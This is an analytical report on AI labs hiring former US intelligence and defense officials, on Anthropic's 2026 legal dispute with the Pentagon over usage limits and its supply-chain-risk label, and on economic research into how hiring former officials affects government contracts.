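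OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and in August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve monitoring its own staff. Constantin (2026) gives these details in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, drawing on a Financial Times report that also described turnstiles and "tented spaces" closing off parts of OpenAI's offices.

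In early 2024 OpenAI advertised for an internal risk investigator with three years' experience, at $140,000 to $275,000 a year. By November 2026 it wanted a senior investigator with eight years' experience and a US security clearance, at up to $500,000 before stock, according to *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). The investigator would piece together evidence from computer logs, access records and interviews, check suppliers, and work with law enforcement if necessary. Anthropic was advertising for an engineer to track state-backed hackers who target AI labs.

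In October 2026 the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer, accusing him of planting a listening device in a company conference room. The Justice Department alleged that he had been in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family. Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that foreign states or competitors might pressure employees after they joined. In November, spying allegations forced out the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, although its board did not think anyone had compromised company secrets.

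Reviews of OpenAI's and Anthropic's defenses, which the Financial Times reported in December 2026, suggest that both labs need more protection than they have. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) put both at or just below level three on RAND's five-level scale, and Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, put both below it. Level three is for stopping organized criminals and insiders, and protection against the most capable states starts at level four. OpenAI had given security as its reason for appointing Nakasone two and a half years earlier, and the reviews make that reason more believable. They don't show that he was a poor choice, since a director can't secure a network by himself.

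The labs could rely more on the government for protection, but it may not offer enough. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage*, reports that military investigators say they help technology companies guard against foreign spies, while some executives describe the help as one-sided. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on interviews and consultations with more than 20 specialists, concludes that labs face threats from states that no single company can handle. It recommends that the government share classified warnings with labs and that the two sides develop better vetting for staff with access to sensitive systems. Several of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, which sells security services to labs, and they disclosed that the recommendations could expand their market. If the government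 adopted the recommendations, labs would have another reason to employ people with clearances.

Intelligence Online instead argued in *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (2026) that AI companies were recruiting former agency heads to win public contracts and reassure the administration, at a time when the companies' stock market values looked fragile.

This is more convincing for the most senior recruits than for the investigators. Ma mentioned Cohen and Luber of Anthropic's advisory council alongside the counterintelligence hires, but Anthropic asked the council to work on applications, partnerships and standards, not on protecting its secrets. Counting the two groups together overstates the labs' interest in defense work.

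Insider-risk teams can mistake employees who raise safety concerns with outsiders for employees who pass information to a foreign government, because the two can look similar in a company's logs. People trained to find leaks may also be poor judges of which leaks serve the public. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers after an investigation into how they had handled sensitive information. The three dispute the company's account, and it isn't clear whether any former intelligence officers took part in the investigation.

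### Counting former Biden officials

On 3 August 2026, the Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) listed 98 senior Biden officials who had joined the AI industry. Nine days later the group put the total at over 100. OpenAI had 22 of them, Anthropic 14, Meta nine and Palantir three, though the group named only two of Palantir's.

These four companies account for 48 of the more than 100 officials, so more than half went elsewhere. The group searched for former officials at any firm that depends heavily on AI, including chipmakers, start-ups, consultancies, lobbying groups and venture capital funds. The total therefore covers a broad industry, not just frontier labs.

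The count covers only the Biden administration, so it can't be used to compare Democratic and Republican ties. It leaves out Driscoll and Liddell, who served under Trump, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policy. Ball joined OpenAI in June 2026 to lead a team on AI policy and internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026).

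Many of the people counted don't work on defense. They include OpenAI's two recruits from the chip subsidy program and the manager of Meta's child safety project. Joel Meyer, formerly of the Department of Homeland Security, runs Anthropic's business with civilian agencies, according to CSET's *Advisory Board*.

A bigger difficulty is that the group does not compare the labs with other employers. When an administration ends, thousands of its appointees need new jobs, and in 2025 AI companies were growing fast and had money to spend. The labs may have pursued former officials harder than banks, law firms or older technology companies did, or they may have been hiring more people of every kind. To find out, someone would have to count the same officials' moves into other industries and adjust for each employer's size. The Revolving Door Project acknowledged that the Trump administration's cuts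 may have pushed out some officials who had planned to stay, but it still considered their choice of AI companies revealing.

The number of former officials is also a poor measure of a lab's political effort. Anthropic had fewer than OpenAI but spent more on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, $3.53 million compared with $2.22 million, according to the group's own figures.

The group wants Democrats to keep these people out of senior posts in a future administration, especially in AI policy and procurement. That aim calls for more caution about its interpretation than about its counts, because it checked work histories against professional biographies and government records and invited corrections. The figures are good evidence that many former officials now work in AI, but not of whether hiring them brought in any defense contracts.

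### From the labs into government

Senior moves from the labs into government seem to be rarer, apart from part-time service such as Detachment 201. In the most prominent case, Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, became head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, in April 2026 and was out in less than a week. Washington Post sources cited by Сизов (2026) in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* said officials forced him to leave because of his past at Anthropic, which the administration was then fighting.

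A former lab employee in that job would have had a conflict of interest, since the center assesses his old employer's models and those of its competitors. Recusal could have dealt with part of the conflict, though the head of so small an office can't easily stay out of its main work. But the reported reason for removing Burns was the quarrel with Anthropic, not a general objection to people from labs.

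His successor, Chris Fall, had worked in government science and resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In November the center still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and its staff were reporting to the White House, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

Paul Christiano is now on the board of OpenAI's foundation while also serving as a senior technical adviser at the center, where he has helped to evaluate frontier models, including their abilities that matter for national security. The OpenAI Foundation said that he would recuse himself at the center from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This largely removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it also takes one of the center's best-known experts off its main task.

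## Anthropic's break with the Pentagon in 2026

At the start of 2026, Anthropic had strong national security ties. It employed former National Security Council staff, had a former acting secretary of defense on its advisory council, and held an agreement with the Pentagon. In early March, after Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers national security, and began removing Claude from its systems. Much of the correspondence has since come out in court, which makes the dispute an unusually good case for studying how much such ties matter when a lab and its customer disagree about something important.

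### The demand and the refusal

The dispute began in fall 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

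Anthropic's policy for Pentagon customers had always contained both limits, and the Pentagon had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance while they were in force. The limits were only contractual. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use.

Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with AI. Agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a powerful model could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. On autonomous weapons, he thought current models were too unreliable to select and engage targets without a human, though he did not reject such weapons in principle. He offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but it did not accept.

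The Pentagon objected to having a supplier decide such questions. A senior official complained in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that the two categories had a large gray area and that nobody could negotiate every use with the company. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks, later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had proposed on 4 December that the military call them in real time if it needed an exception. If he described the offer correctly, it was a poor one, because a commander can't wait for a company's answer during an operation.

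The Pentagon became more suspicious after an incident in January, when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that this raised concerns that Anthropic might disable its software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood the episode, and Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

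Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered on 9 January that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. The demand went beyond Anthropic, and Axios reported that the Pentagon was pressing four labs to accept it. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Hegseth threatened otherwise to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, pointing out that the threats contradicted each other because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

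### The designation and OpenAI's agreement

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called the company a "radical left, woke company." A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. Two of Anthropic's biggest investors, Amazon and Google, are military contractors. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, called the ban "flatly illegal" in *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). He thought the Pentagon should simply have canceled the contract.

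The formal designation, dated 3 March, was narrower and excluded Anthropic from work on national security systems. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." But within days he denied on social media that any negotiations were active.

OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified systems on 27 February, hours after Hegseth's announcement. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) described it as the deal Anthropic wouldn't sign. But the limits OpenAI announced look much like Anthropic's. OpenAI ruled out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions. It also claimed its agreement had more guardrails than Anthropic's and said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to all AI companies.

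The two companies probably differed over who could enforce the limits. Hegseth's order required "any lawful use" wording, so OpenAI presumably accepted it. If so, its red lines restrict the Pentagon only where the law already does, or where OpenAI can enforce them with its own technical safeguards. Amodei dismissed those safeguards as "safety theater" in a staff memo that leaked in early March, but he was not a neutral judge because Anthropic had just lost the business to OpenAI.

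### Two lawsuits

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The first, section 3252 of the U.S. Code's title on the armed forces, concerns the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The second is a 2018 law on supply-chain security, and challenges to designations under it must go to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

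Anthropic won the first case on 27 August. Judge Rita Lin of the California court found that the company could not access, change or shut down Claude once the military had it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin concluded that the Pentagon had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public. She also thought the Pentagon had not behaved as if it feared sabotage, because it had kept negotiating after the designation.

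On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 against Anthropic. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it stops working as intended, and the majority held that the person's motives don't matter. Anthropic can't alter a model that the military already has, but it trains each new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using old ones forever. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim because, in its view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions about AI.

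Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, argued that "manipulation" in this law means deception, and that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her worry seems justified, since every lab trains its own new models and could in theory build refusals into them. On the majority's reading, OpenAI could become a supply-chain risk if it insisted on its red lines against the Pentagon's wishes.

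The designation under the 2018 law therefore stands, and the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the request, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

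### What the former officials did

Amodei did much of Anthropic's negotiating himself. The California court describes his emails with Michael from December to March and names only one other Anthropic negotiator, Sarah Heck, the head of policy, who went with Amodei to the meeting on 24 February. The court does not mention Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, whose team reportedly took part in the talks.

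The Daily Wire also cited a public remark by Chhabra to support the fear that Anthropic might cut off American troops. He had said that the company catches and shuts down Russian, Chinese and North Korean attempts to misuse its models. The comparison is weak because Anthropic can monitor its commercial service but not the models running on the Pentagon's systems.

At least one member of the advisory council defended Anthropic in public. Josh Hodges, a former national security adviser to House Speaker Mike Johnson, told Fox News that the company was "putting America first." The court's account of the negotiations mentions neither the council nor Chris Liddell, who had joined the board two weeks before the break. Liddell and the council members may have tried to help in private. Anthropic asked at least one of its investors to say nothing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic’s investors don’t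 have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*. It may have asked its advisers to do the same.

Many former officials supported Anthropic in court. Twenty-two former senior military leaders, including former secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force and Michael Hayden, a retired general who once ran the CIA, accused Hegseth of retribution against a company that had displeased him, Newsday reported. A separate group of former national security officials argued that the Pentagon could buy from someone else but could not punish Anthropic for its beliefs, according to the Society for the Rule of Law's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic PBC vs. Department of War* (2026). Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary, also joined a brief for Anthropic, as did Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser who went to OpenAI three months later. Both appear in the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's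 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

More than 30 employees of Anthropic's competitors Google and OpenAI, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting the company (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). The government had fewer allies in court. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argued that private companies should not dictate the terms of war (O'Neill, 2026, *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*).

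At OpenAI, Katrina Mulligan and Sasha Baker had a clearer role in explaining the agreement than in negotiating it. Joseph Larson, formerly of the Pentagon's AI office, reportedly directed the company's work on it. Sam Altman opened his own talks with the Pentagon only on 25 February, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI*, and OpenAI signed two days later. Larson's knowledge of how the Pentagon buys AI may well have made the deal faster, but OpenAI's willingness to accept the terms probably mattered more than whom it employed. Hegseth had told Amodei on 24 February that he had many other vendors to choose from, and the Pentagon also looked to Google and xAI to take over Anthropic's work.

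### How much the ties were worth

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms despite its ties to many former officials, and it suffered serious consequences, though critics of the revolving door often worry that such officials will pull a company toward whatever the military wants. The ties also did not protect Anthropic from the designation, a label meant for foreign adversaries, even though a former acting secretary of defense was on the council.

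The quality of Anthropic's models seems to have done more to repair relations. In April the company announced Mythos, a model with such strong hacking abilities that Anthropic released it only to selected organizations. Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, met Amodei that month, and that the Treasury was among the agencies that wanted access. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported that by May the White House was moving back toward Anthropic because the company's best models were too powerful to ignore. Former officials may have helped arrange the briefings on Mythos, but the model's hacking abilities gave the agencies an obvious reason to attend.

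One could object that Anthropic had ties to the wrong administration. Chhabra and several colleagues had served under Biden, and the Trump administration had complained about them since 2025. Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's politics as well as its contract terms. If Lin was right that the Pentagon was retaliating against a critic, the case is better evidence about how this administration treats opponents than about former officials in general.

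However, OpenAI employed more former Biden officials than Anthropic, by the Revolving Door Project's count, and still got the agreement. Anthropic had also recruited Republicans to its council and its board. Biden-era hires may have made a bad relationship worse, but they can't by themselves explain why the Pentagon dropped Anthropic and signed with OpenAI. The D.C. Circuit's explanation, that Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon considered essential, fits this comparison better.

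Ties might also help a lab enter defense work without giving it much influence over the terms. Anthropic was the first lab on the government's classified networks, and its facility clearance took 18 months of vetting, a process that former officials understand well. The timing only partly supports this idea. Anthropic's partnership with Palantir came before Chhabra's documented time at the company, and its Pentagon award came before the council, so any help with entry would have had to come from earlier hires such as Michael Sellitto or from Palantir's own contacts.

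Former officials may also have influenced the terms a good deal before the talks failed. By January 2026 Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, and the company then offered to drop most of the remaining restrictions. The court's account doesn't identify who inside Anthropic argued for these concessions. The last two limits were the hardest to give up because Amodei considered them essential to his purpose in helping found the company. With the same advisers but a less committed chief executive, Anthropic might have signed.

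## What research on government contractors shows about hiring officials

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a single, unusual case. Economists and government auditors have studied thousands of ordinary companies that hired former officials, most of them long before the AI labs did. Their results give a rough idea of how much hiring a former official changes a company's sales to the government, and of how hard that change is to measure.

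### Expertise, access and favors

A former official may help a company through expertise. He knows how an agency plans its budget, writes its requirements and judges bids, and can teach this to people who have never sold to a government. Much of this knowledge is also useful at other agencies, because they buy under similar rules.

A former official has access when his old colleagues take his calls and tell him what they need. That access is most valuable at the agency he has just left, and it declines as those colleagues retire or change jobs.

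An official can also do a company favors while still in office, and the company can later reward him with a job. Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force official, agreed to an inflated price for leasing tanker aircraft from Boeing and gave the company confidential information about a competitor. She then took a job at Boeing and was later sentenced to nine months in jail.

Researchers can partly tell these mechanisms apart by the timing of contracts.

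| Mechanism | When contracts should increase | Which agencies should award them |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | soon after the hire | the official's old agency and others |
| Access | after the hire, and mainly after any cooling-off period | the official's old agency |
| Favors | before the hire | the official's old agency |

These findings are harder to interpret because a company that expects government business has good reason to hire someone who understands the customer. Contracts will then follow the hire even if the official made no difference to them.

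### Contracts before and after an appointment

The broadest evidence comes from *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025), which traced the careers of 420,153 people in top positions at 12,869 firms from 2000 to 2018. In an average year, about half of the firms had someone in a top position who had worked for a federal agency, and 18 percent had someone who had joined within two years of leaving an agency. More of these recent arrivals came from the Pentagon than from any other agency.

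Their method, called an event study, compares the same firm in the years before and after an appointment. Suppose a software company hires a Navy official in 2010. The researchers take the company's chance of getting a Navy contract in 2007 and earlier as the baseline, and measure how much the chance in each later year differs from it. To isolate what is specific to that company and the Navy, they remove any change that affected all of the company's dealings with the government that year, and any change in what the Navy bought from the whole software industry.

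On average, a firm got a contract from a given agency in 2.75 percent of years. In the year after a firm appointed an official, the chance was 2.2 percentage points above the baseline, an increase equal to 82 percent of that average, and it was still about as high three or more years later. In a summary for general readers, Emery and Faccio described firms as "almost twice as likely" to win contracts after hiring an official.

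But the chance was already 2.1 points above the baseline in the year before the appointment, so nearly all of the increase happened before the official arrived.

Emery and Faccio think expertise explains the hires better than favors do, although favors would also produce an early increase. Firms gained nothing from officials who had left their agency more than two years earlier (typically 14 years), so the benefit seems to depend on recent knowledge or contacts. The increase also lasted longer than the effect of a favor done in office plausibly would. When Emery and Faccio compared the firms with similar ones that had hired no recent official, the early increase shrank to 1.4 points and was no longer statistically significant, but the later increase remained.

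The researchers also examined presidential appointees who changed jobs just after an election. These appointees had the most power to do favors and the most reason to, since many expected to lose their posts. The researchers found no significant increase in contracts before such moves, but the estimate is very imprecise, which weakens the test. The central estimate for the year before the move was an increase of almost five points, more than twice the figure for all officials, though chance could easily account for it.

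Emery and Faccio explain the early increase by saying that firms hire officials to manage contracts they have just won or expect to win. That is probably right, but it makes it harder to credit the officials with the later contracts. If the software company's Navy business was already growing in 2009, it might well have kept growing in 2011 without the new hire. Emery and Faccio call their main findings descriptive and do not claim that the appointments caused the contracts. They also count personal connections as a form of knowledge, so their results can't separate expertise from access.

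The government may pay more even when nobody has traded favors. For example, a firm might bid low because its new executive knows how readily the agency agrees to price increases. Firms with a recent official in a top position later got price increases on 2.1 percent of their contracts, compared with 0.86 percent for other firms, and their increases were larger. The difference was concentrated in fixed-price contracts, which agencies mostly use for simple purchases, so complicated projects don't explain it. Emery and Faccio's rough estimate of the extra cost over the whole period is $27.5 billion, which they got by applying average differences to $813 billion of contracts.

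Some officials seem to plan for private jobs while in office. Certain limits on later employment apply only above a salary threshold. *Closing the Revolving Door*, by Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, used payroll data on 23 million federal employees and found unusually many just below that threshold, which suggests that some accepted lower pay to avoid the limits. The pattern was strongest in agencies with broad regulatory powers. It shows that officials care about later jobs, but it does not show that they award contracts to get them.

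### What investors expect

Share prices offer another measure of what a hire is worth, since investors lose money if they misjudge it. *The Value of the Revolving Door* (Luechinger and Moser, 2012) studied Senate-confirmed Pentagon appointees from the first President Bush to Obama. It used 85 announcements that someone connected to a listed company would join the Pentagon, and 85 that a listed company was hiring a former appointee.

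The researchers used each company's earlier trading to estimate how its shares usually moved with the market. They then subtracted the predicted movement from the actual movement on the day of the announcement. If the market's rise would normally lift a share by 1 percent and the share rises by 1.8 percent, the remaining 0.8 percent is the "abnormal return." They left out announcements that coincided with other important company news, such as earnings.

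When the Pentagon appointed someone from a company, the company's shares rose by an extra 0.82 percent that day. Excluding appointments that investors had largely foreseen, the extra rise was 1.20 percent, or 1.40 percent over two days. When a company hired a former appointee, its shares rose by an extra 0.79 percent, or 1.05 percent over two days. For a company worth $10 billion, a 0.79 percent rise is worth $79 million, far more than any official's salary.

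The evidence on companies' hires is weaker than the evidence on Pentagon appointments. It is significant only at the 10 percent level, a lenient standard, and depends partly on a few extreme cases. Hiring someone from the Pentagon's highest posts brought no larger gain than hiring other appointees, which is a little surprising if investors were mainly paying for influence.

Luechinger and Moser found it hard to explain the gains by anything other than conflicts of interest. For companies' hires this goes too far, because expertise is valuable too. Investors may also infer from an announcement that the company is about to pursue defense work, and react to that plan more than to the person. The gains probably don't reflect a general liking for prominent directors, because an earlier study that Luechinger and Moser cite found no such increase when the same companies appointed comparable directors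 without political connections.

The stronger result concerns people who moved from industry into the Pentagon, as the executives in Detachment 201 did. But those appointees held senior posts with authority over budgets, rules or purchases. A reserve officer who advises for a few weeks a year and stays out of vendor selection is probably worth much less to his company.

### Start-ups and the 2019 government shutdown

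To separate an official's effect from anticipation, a researcher needs hires that happened for reasons unrelated to a company's prospects. In *From D.C. to VC*, Eliet-Doillet (2025) identified the federal shutdown that began in December 2018 as a possible source of such hires. It lasted 35 days, and about 800,000 federal employees missed two paychecks. The shutdown resulted from a dispute over a border wall, which was unrelated to any start-up's contracts.

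Eliet-Doillet studied former officials who joined venture capital firms and then led investments in start-ups or sat on their boards. The shutdown pushed more people than usual out of some agencies, so start-ups in industries that sold a lot to those agencies should have found it easier to get a suitable former official. She used this difference to predict which start-ups would get one, then compared their federal awards over the next five years.

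Start-ups with a former official won about $1 million more, compared with a sample average of $260,000. In a separate comparison of start-ups before and after an official arrived, the amount they won did not increase significantly in the two years beforehand but clearly increased afterward. This pattern is evidence against favors and makes anticipation a less likely explanation than it is for Emery and Faccio's larger firms.

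She also used the cooling-off rules to separate access from expertise. Awards from the official's own former unit came almost entirely after a one-year ban on contact had expired, while awards from other units, which the official could contact freely, came even during the ban. Both access and expertise therefore seem to matter. However, the ban covers only former senior officials, and her sample includes people of various ranks, so the ban may not explain every delay.

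The shutdown disrupted operations at nine departments, but not at the Pentagon, so the main estimate probably applies more to officials from other agencies. Agencies that lost staff may also have changed what they bought, which could have affected start-ups' awards directly.

Venture capital firms that hired officials benefited mostly by choosing companies well. Start-ups that a firm added after hiring an official won more government awards, but those it already owned showed no reliable gain. The officials apparently recognized which products the government would want. That skill is less useful to a lab, which hires an official to help sell models it already makes. But officials also choose their employers, and they may prefer labs whose government business is about to grow.

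### What the auditors' counts leave out

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 52 large contractors employed 2,435 former senior and acquisition officials from the Pentagon in 2006 (*Defense Contracting*, 2008). The companies' own records showed only 1,263, which suggests that many companies didn't know which of their employees were former officials.

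GAO estimated that at least 422 of these people could have worked on their former agency's contracts, and at least nine on contracts they had overseen. GAO did not design the study to find violations, and both kinds of work can be legal.

GAO's later report, *Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021), found 1,718 such people at 14 contractors in 2019. GAO examined far fewer companies this time, so the lower total doesn't mean that the practice declined. About 94 percent had held acquisition jobs such as program manager or contracting officer. Former generals, admirals and senior civilians, whose moves make the news, accounted for only 102.

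Weapons makers employed nearly all of the former officials. Northrop Grumman had 289 and received $4.8 billion from the Pentagon that year. McKesson, which distributes medicines, had ten or fewer and received $2.7 billion. A company that sells standard goods can evidently sell a lot to the Pentagon without many former officials. Weapons makers may need more of them because they develop products to the military's specifications over many years. AI labs fall in between, since they sell the same basic models to everyone but also build prototypes for the Pentagon.

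The 2021 count leaves out anyone hired before 2017 and contractors to which the Pentagon committed less than $500 million in the year. A lab whose only Pentagon business was one of the 2025 prototype awards would fall far below that threshold. Because GAO started from Pentagon personnel records, it also missed people who had worked only at the White House or the CIA. It did not check whether anyone's new work was related to their old duties. GAO's figures and the Revolving Door Project's list of former Biden officials show how common such hires are, but they don't measure what the hires achieve.

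### How well the results apply to AI labs

OpenAI and Anthropic were private when they made most of the hires described earlier, so they had no share price to show how investors reacted. Google and Meta are listed, but they are so large that hiring a policy adviser would hardly move their share prices. The start-ups in Eliet-Doillet's study resemble the labs more closely in some ways. They were private, most were software companies, and few belonged to industries that sell mainly to the government. However, an extra $1 million over five years matters much more to a start-up than to a lab with billions in revenue.

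The labs also received their 2025 awards as other transaction agreements, which grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, according to Eliet-Doillet. These agreements are flexible and leave officials more discretion, so a lab may have gained less than the firms in older studies from knowing the ordinary purchasing regulations, and more from knowing the officials.

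A bigger problem is that these studies measure contracts or what investors expect to gain, not whether a company is willing to do military work. Emery and Faccio included firms that had never sold to a given agency, but only in industries where the agency had bought from another firm. If a lab bans military use, that ban is a more basic obstacle than a lack of expertise or access, and the order of hires and contracts can't show who lifted it.

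Emery and Faccio's figures allow a rough estimate of how often a contract that follows a hire would not have happened without it. In the year after an appointment, the chance of a contract was about 5 percent, 2.2 percentage points above the usual level. If the officials caused that entire increase, a little under half of the contracts depended on them. If the growth that began before the appointment would have continued anyway, officials account for only about 0.2 points, or one contract in 25. For a lab that was already seeking defense customers when it hired its first former officials, the lower figure is probably closer.

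## Whether the ties caused the turn to defense work

Four explanations could account for the labs hiring former officials and moving into military work in the same few years.

The officials may have caused the labs' turn to defense work. If they did, their appointments to influential posts should predate a lab's rule change, and some document or recollection should show them arguing for it. Labs that employed them should also have taken up defense work earlier, or gone further, than labs that didn't.

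The labs' leaders may instead have decided to seek defense customers and then hired people to help. If so, most appointments would come after the policy changes, and the new hires would mainly carry out the policy, for example by reviewing customers' plans and negotiating terms.

Outside pressure could have led the companies both to hire national security officials and to change their policies. The pressures usually cited are rivalry with China, the need for revenue and a changed political climate. If so, labs under the same pressure should have turned to defense work at about the same time, whether or not they had hired such officials.

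Hiring former officials and relaxing policies may also have reinforced each other. A lab might relax its rules a little, hire a few former officials to find customers, and relax the rules again when those customers asked for more. If so, appointments and policy changes should alternate, and the labs with the most former officials should end up with the loosest rules.

Critics of the revolving door rarely claim that officials persuaded a reluctant lab to take on military work. The Revolving Door Project calls such hiring a tool for getting the industry what it wants, "from lax regulations to lucrative contracts." Burke suggests that after lifting its ban on military use, OpenAI hired officials to be well placed for contracts that could cover its losses. In both accounts, the company already has a goal and hires officials to reach it. These critics worry much more about how the officials will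 affect the government than about how they will affect the labs.

### The order of events at each company

| Company | Tie | Date | Policy or defense work | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Will Hurd on the board | May 2021 to June 2023 | ban on military use in force | until January 2024 |
| OpenAI | Katrina Mulligan on staff; Paul Nakasone on the board | from February 2024; from June 2024 | end of the ban | January 2024 |
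| Anthropic | Michael Sellitto on staff | by the end of 2023 | exceptions for intelligence agencies | mid-2024 |
| Anthropic | advisory council | August 2025 | Pentagon award; plan to allow cyber operations | July 2025; October 2025 |
| Meta | Andrew Bosworth's Army commission | June 2025 | opening of Llama to defense agencies | November 2024 |
| Google | no prominent appointment reported | | end of the weapons pledge | February 2025 |
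| Palantir | Shyam Sankar's Army commission | June 2025 | work for national security agencies | by 2008 |

Hurd, a former CIA officer, sat on OpenAI's board for two years while the ban stayed in force, so having a director with an intelligence background was not enough to start the turn to defense work. His tenure is limited evidence, though, because he left only seven months after ChatGPT came out, and for most of his time there OpenAI had little that an army would have wanted to buy. Nakasone and Mulligan joined after the ban had ended, so they could not have argued against it from inside the company.

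If anyone with a national security background pushed for OpenAI's new policy, it was most likely Anna Makanju, the company's vice president of global affairs. Mulligan recalled her as the one colleague who might already have had such a background. Makanju also defended the policy publicly at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 16 January 2024, though a head of global affairs would have had to defend it no matter who proposed it. No published account credits her with the idea.

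The timing is more consistent with influence at Anthropic, where Sellitto, formerly of the National Security Council, had been on staff for about half a year when the company wrote its first exceptions for intelligence agencies.

A later change at Anthropic fits even better with the idea that the officials had influence. In October 2025, Axios' *Anthropic plans national security expansion* reported that the company intended to widen its national security rules in four ways. One change would let customers such as the Pentagon use Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security work, to conduct cyber operations as long as a human stayed in the loop. Until then, they had used Claude only for tasks such as analyzing cyber threats. Tarun Chhabra had by then been running national security policy at Anthropic for at least four months, and the advisory council was six weeks old.

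The source who described the plan to Axios gave another reason, saying that models across the industry had become more capable and reliable and that Anthropic had been considering for months how to adjust its policies. Both accounts could be true, because somebody had to judge whether the models were reliable enough for cyber operations, and a former security official would be an obvious person to ask. Former officials probably had a better chance of influencing this policy change than any other at the labs.

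Bosworth became a reserve officer seven months after Meta opened Llama to defense agencies, so his commission can't have caused the decision. Nick Clegg, who announced the decision, had been Britain's deputy prime minister but had no career in American defense or intelligence.

### Google and Palantir

Google is the closest example of a lab that turned to defense work without a comparable appointment. It dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025, and nobody has reported a figure like Nakasone joining its leadership beforehand. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, signed the announcement. Google did have at least one former defense official on its national security team, and its government sales business presumably employed others whom no watchdog has counted. Still, its reversal suggests that a lab can change its position on weapons without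 first appointing a famous general.

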